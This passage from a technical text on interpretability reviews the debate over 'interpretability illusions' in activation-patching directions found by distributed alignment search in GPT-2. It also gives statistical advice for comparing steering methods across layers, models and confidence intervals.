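An edit can change the output as intended without changing the model's representation of the attribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It works the same way as the earlier toy case, where exchanging one direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state. The direction combines a disconnected part, which has no effect on later layers, with a dormant part, which hardly varies between texts but would affect the output if it changed.

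The demonstration uses a small version of GPT-2 and sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gave something to someone. The text stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The attribute is whether the repeated name, here John, comes first or second in the introduction. Earlier work had found that the attention heads perform most of this task and that the feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

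Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction inside that network and one in the hidden state after the layer. The network has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. To test for the illusion, they removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap. (For the hidden state, they counted a dimension as disconnected if the three heads that matter most for the task ignore it.)

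The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference in logits. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100% it has typically reversed.

| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the network | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction inside the network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
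| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Inside the network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers can't read, and copying all the activations didn't help at all. In the hidden state, the effect hardly depended on that part. The hidden-state direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those three heads' attention between the names.

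Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such directions are real facts about how a network represents information, and that the test can reject a faithful direction. Their example, taken from the original paper, is a toy network that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the signal, and copying it from a run with $x = 5$ into one with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and copying along what remains raises the output only to 1.8.

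This depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would strengthen their objection, but when rescaled to length 1, it moves the output all the way to 5. The illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes the rescaled test, because its remaining part points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones.

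In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. In the first, the direction inside the network changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half the preference. But in GPT-2 the right name was typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, so removing almost half of the logit difference is a substantial change. Their criticism of a second experiment, on recalling facts, is stronger. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so it only had to learn to return the other fact's answer.

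Makelov and colleagues have another reason to doubt the direction inside the network. They could find an effective direction there even after replacing its weights with random ones, so it is hard to argue that training had stored the attribute there.

Both groups found a direction in the hidden state that works well, and Wu and colleagues' version changed 70% of the answers as predicted. It is therefore safer to edit the hidden state than the activations inside a feed-forward network, and to include a swap of the whole vector for comparison. Directions trained on the output are the most prone to this problem. A mean difference is less prone to it, because a coordinate with the same average in both classes adds nothing to the difference.

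### Layers, attributes, models and intervals

Comparing the methods at a single layer can favour one of them, especially if that layer was chosen for its probe accuracy. Jiang notes that when several layers tie for the highest accuracy, the measured effect depends on how the software breaks the tie. It is better to compare the methods at several shared layers, and also with each at its own best layer, chosen on the tuning data.

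Confidence intervals should describe the difference between the methods on the same questions. Sadeghi and Becker resample the test questions 1,000 times, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time. Because both methods are tested on the same questions in every sample, variation in question difficulty largely cancels out. For TruthfulQA, they keep all the answers to a question together, since those answers aren't independent.

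Results from related models aren't independent. Three models give six ordered pairs for testing transfer, and each model is in four of them, so one unusual model can affect most of the results. Running many tests also risks false positives. If there were no real differences, 60 tests at the 5% level would still produce about three significant results.

Deciding in advance what counts as a win makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. Sadeghi and Becker required an intermediate direction to beat the mean difference by at least 10% on new data. For truthfulness in Qwen, the margin was 9.6%, so they recorded a failure.
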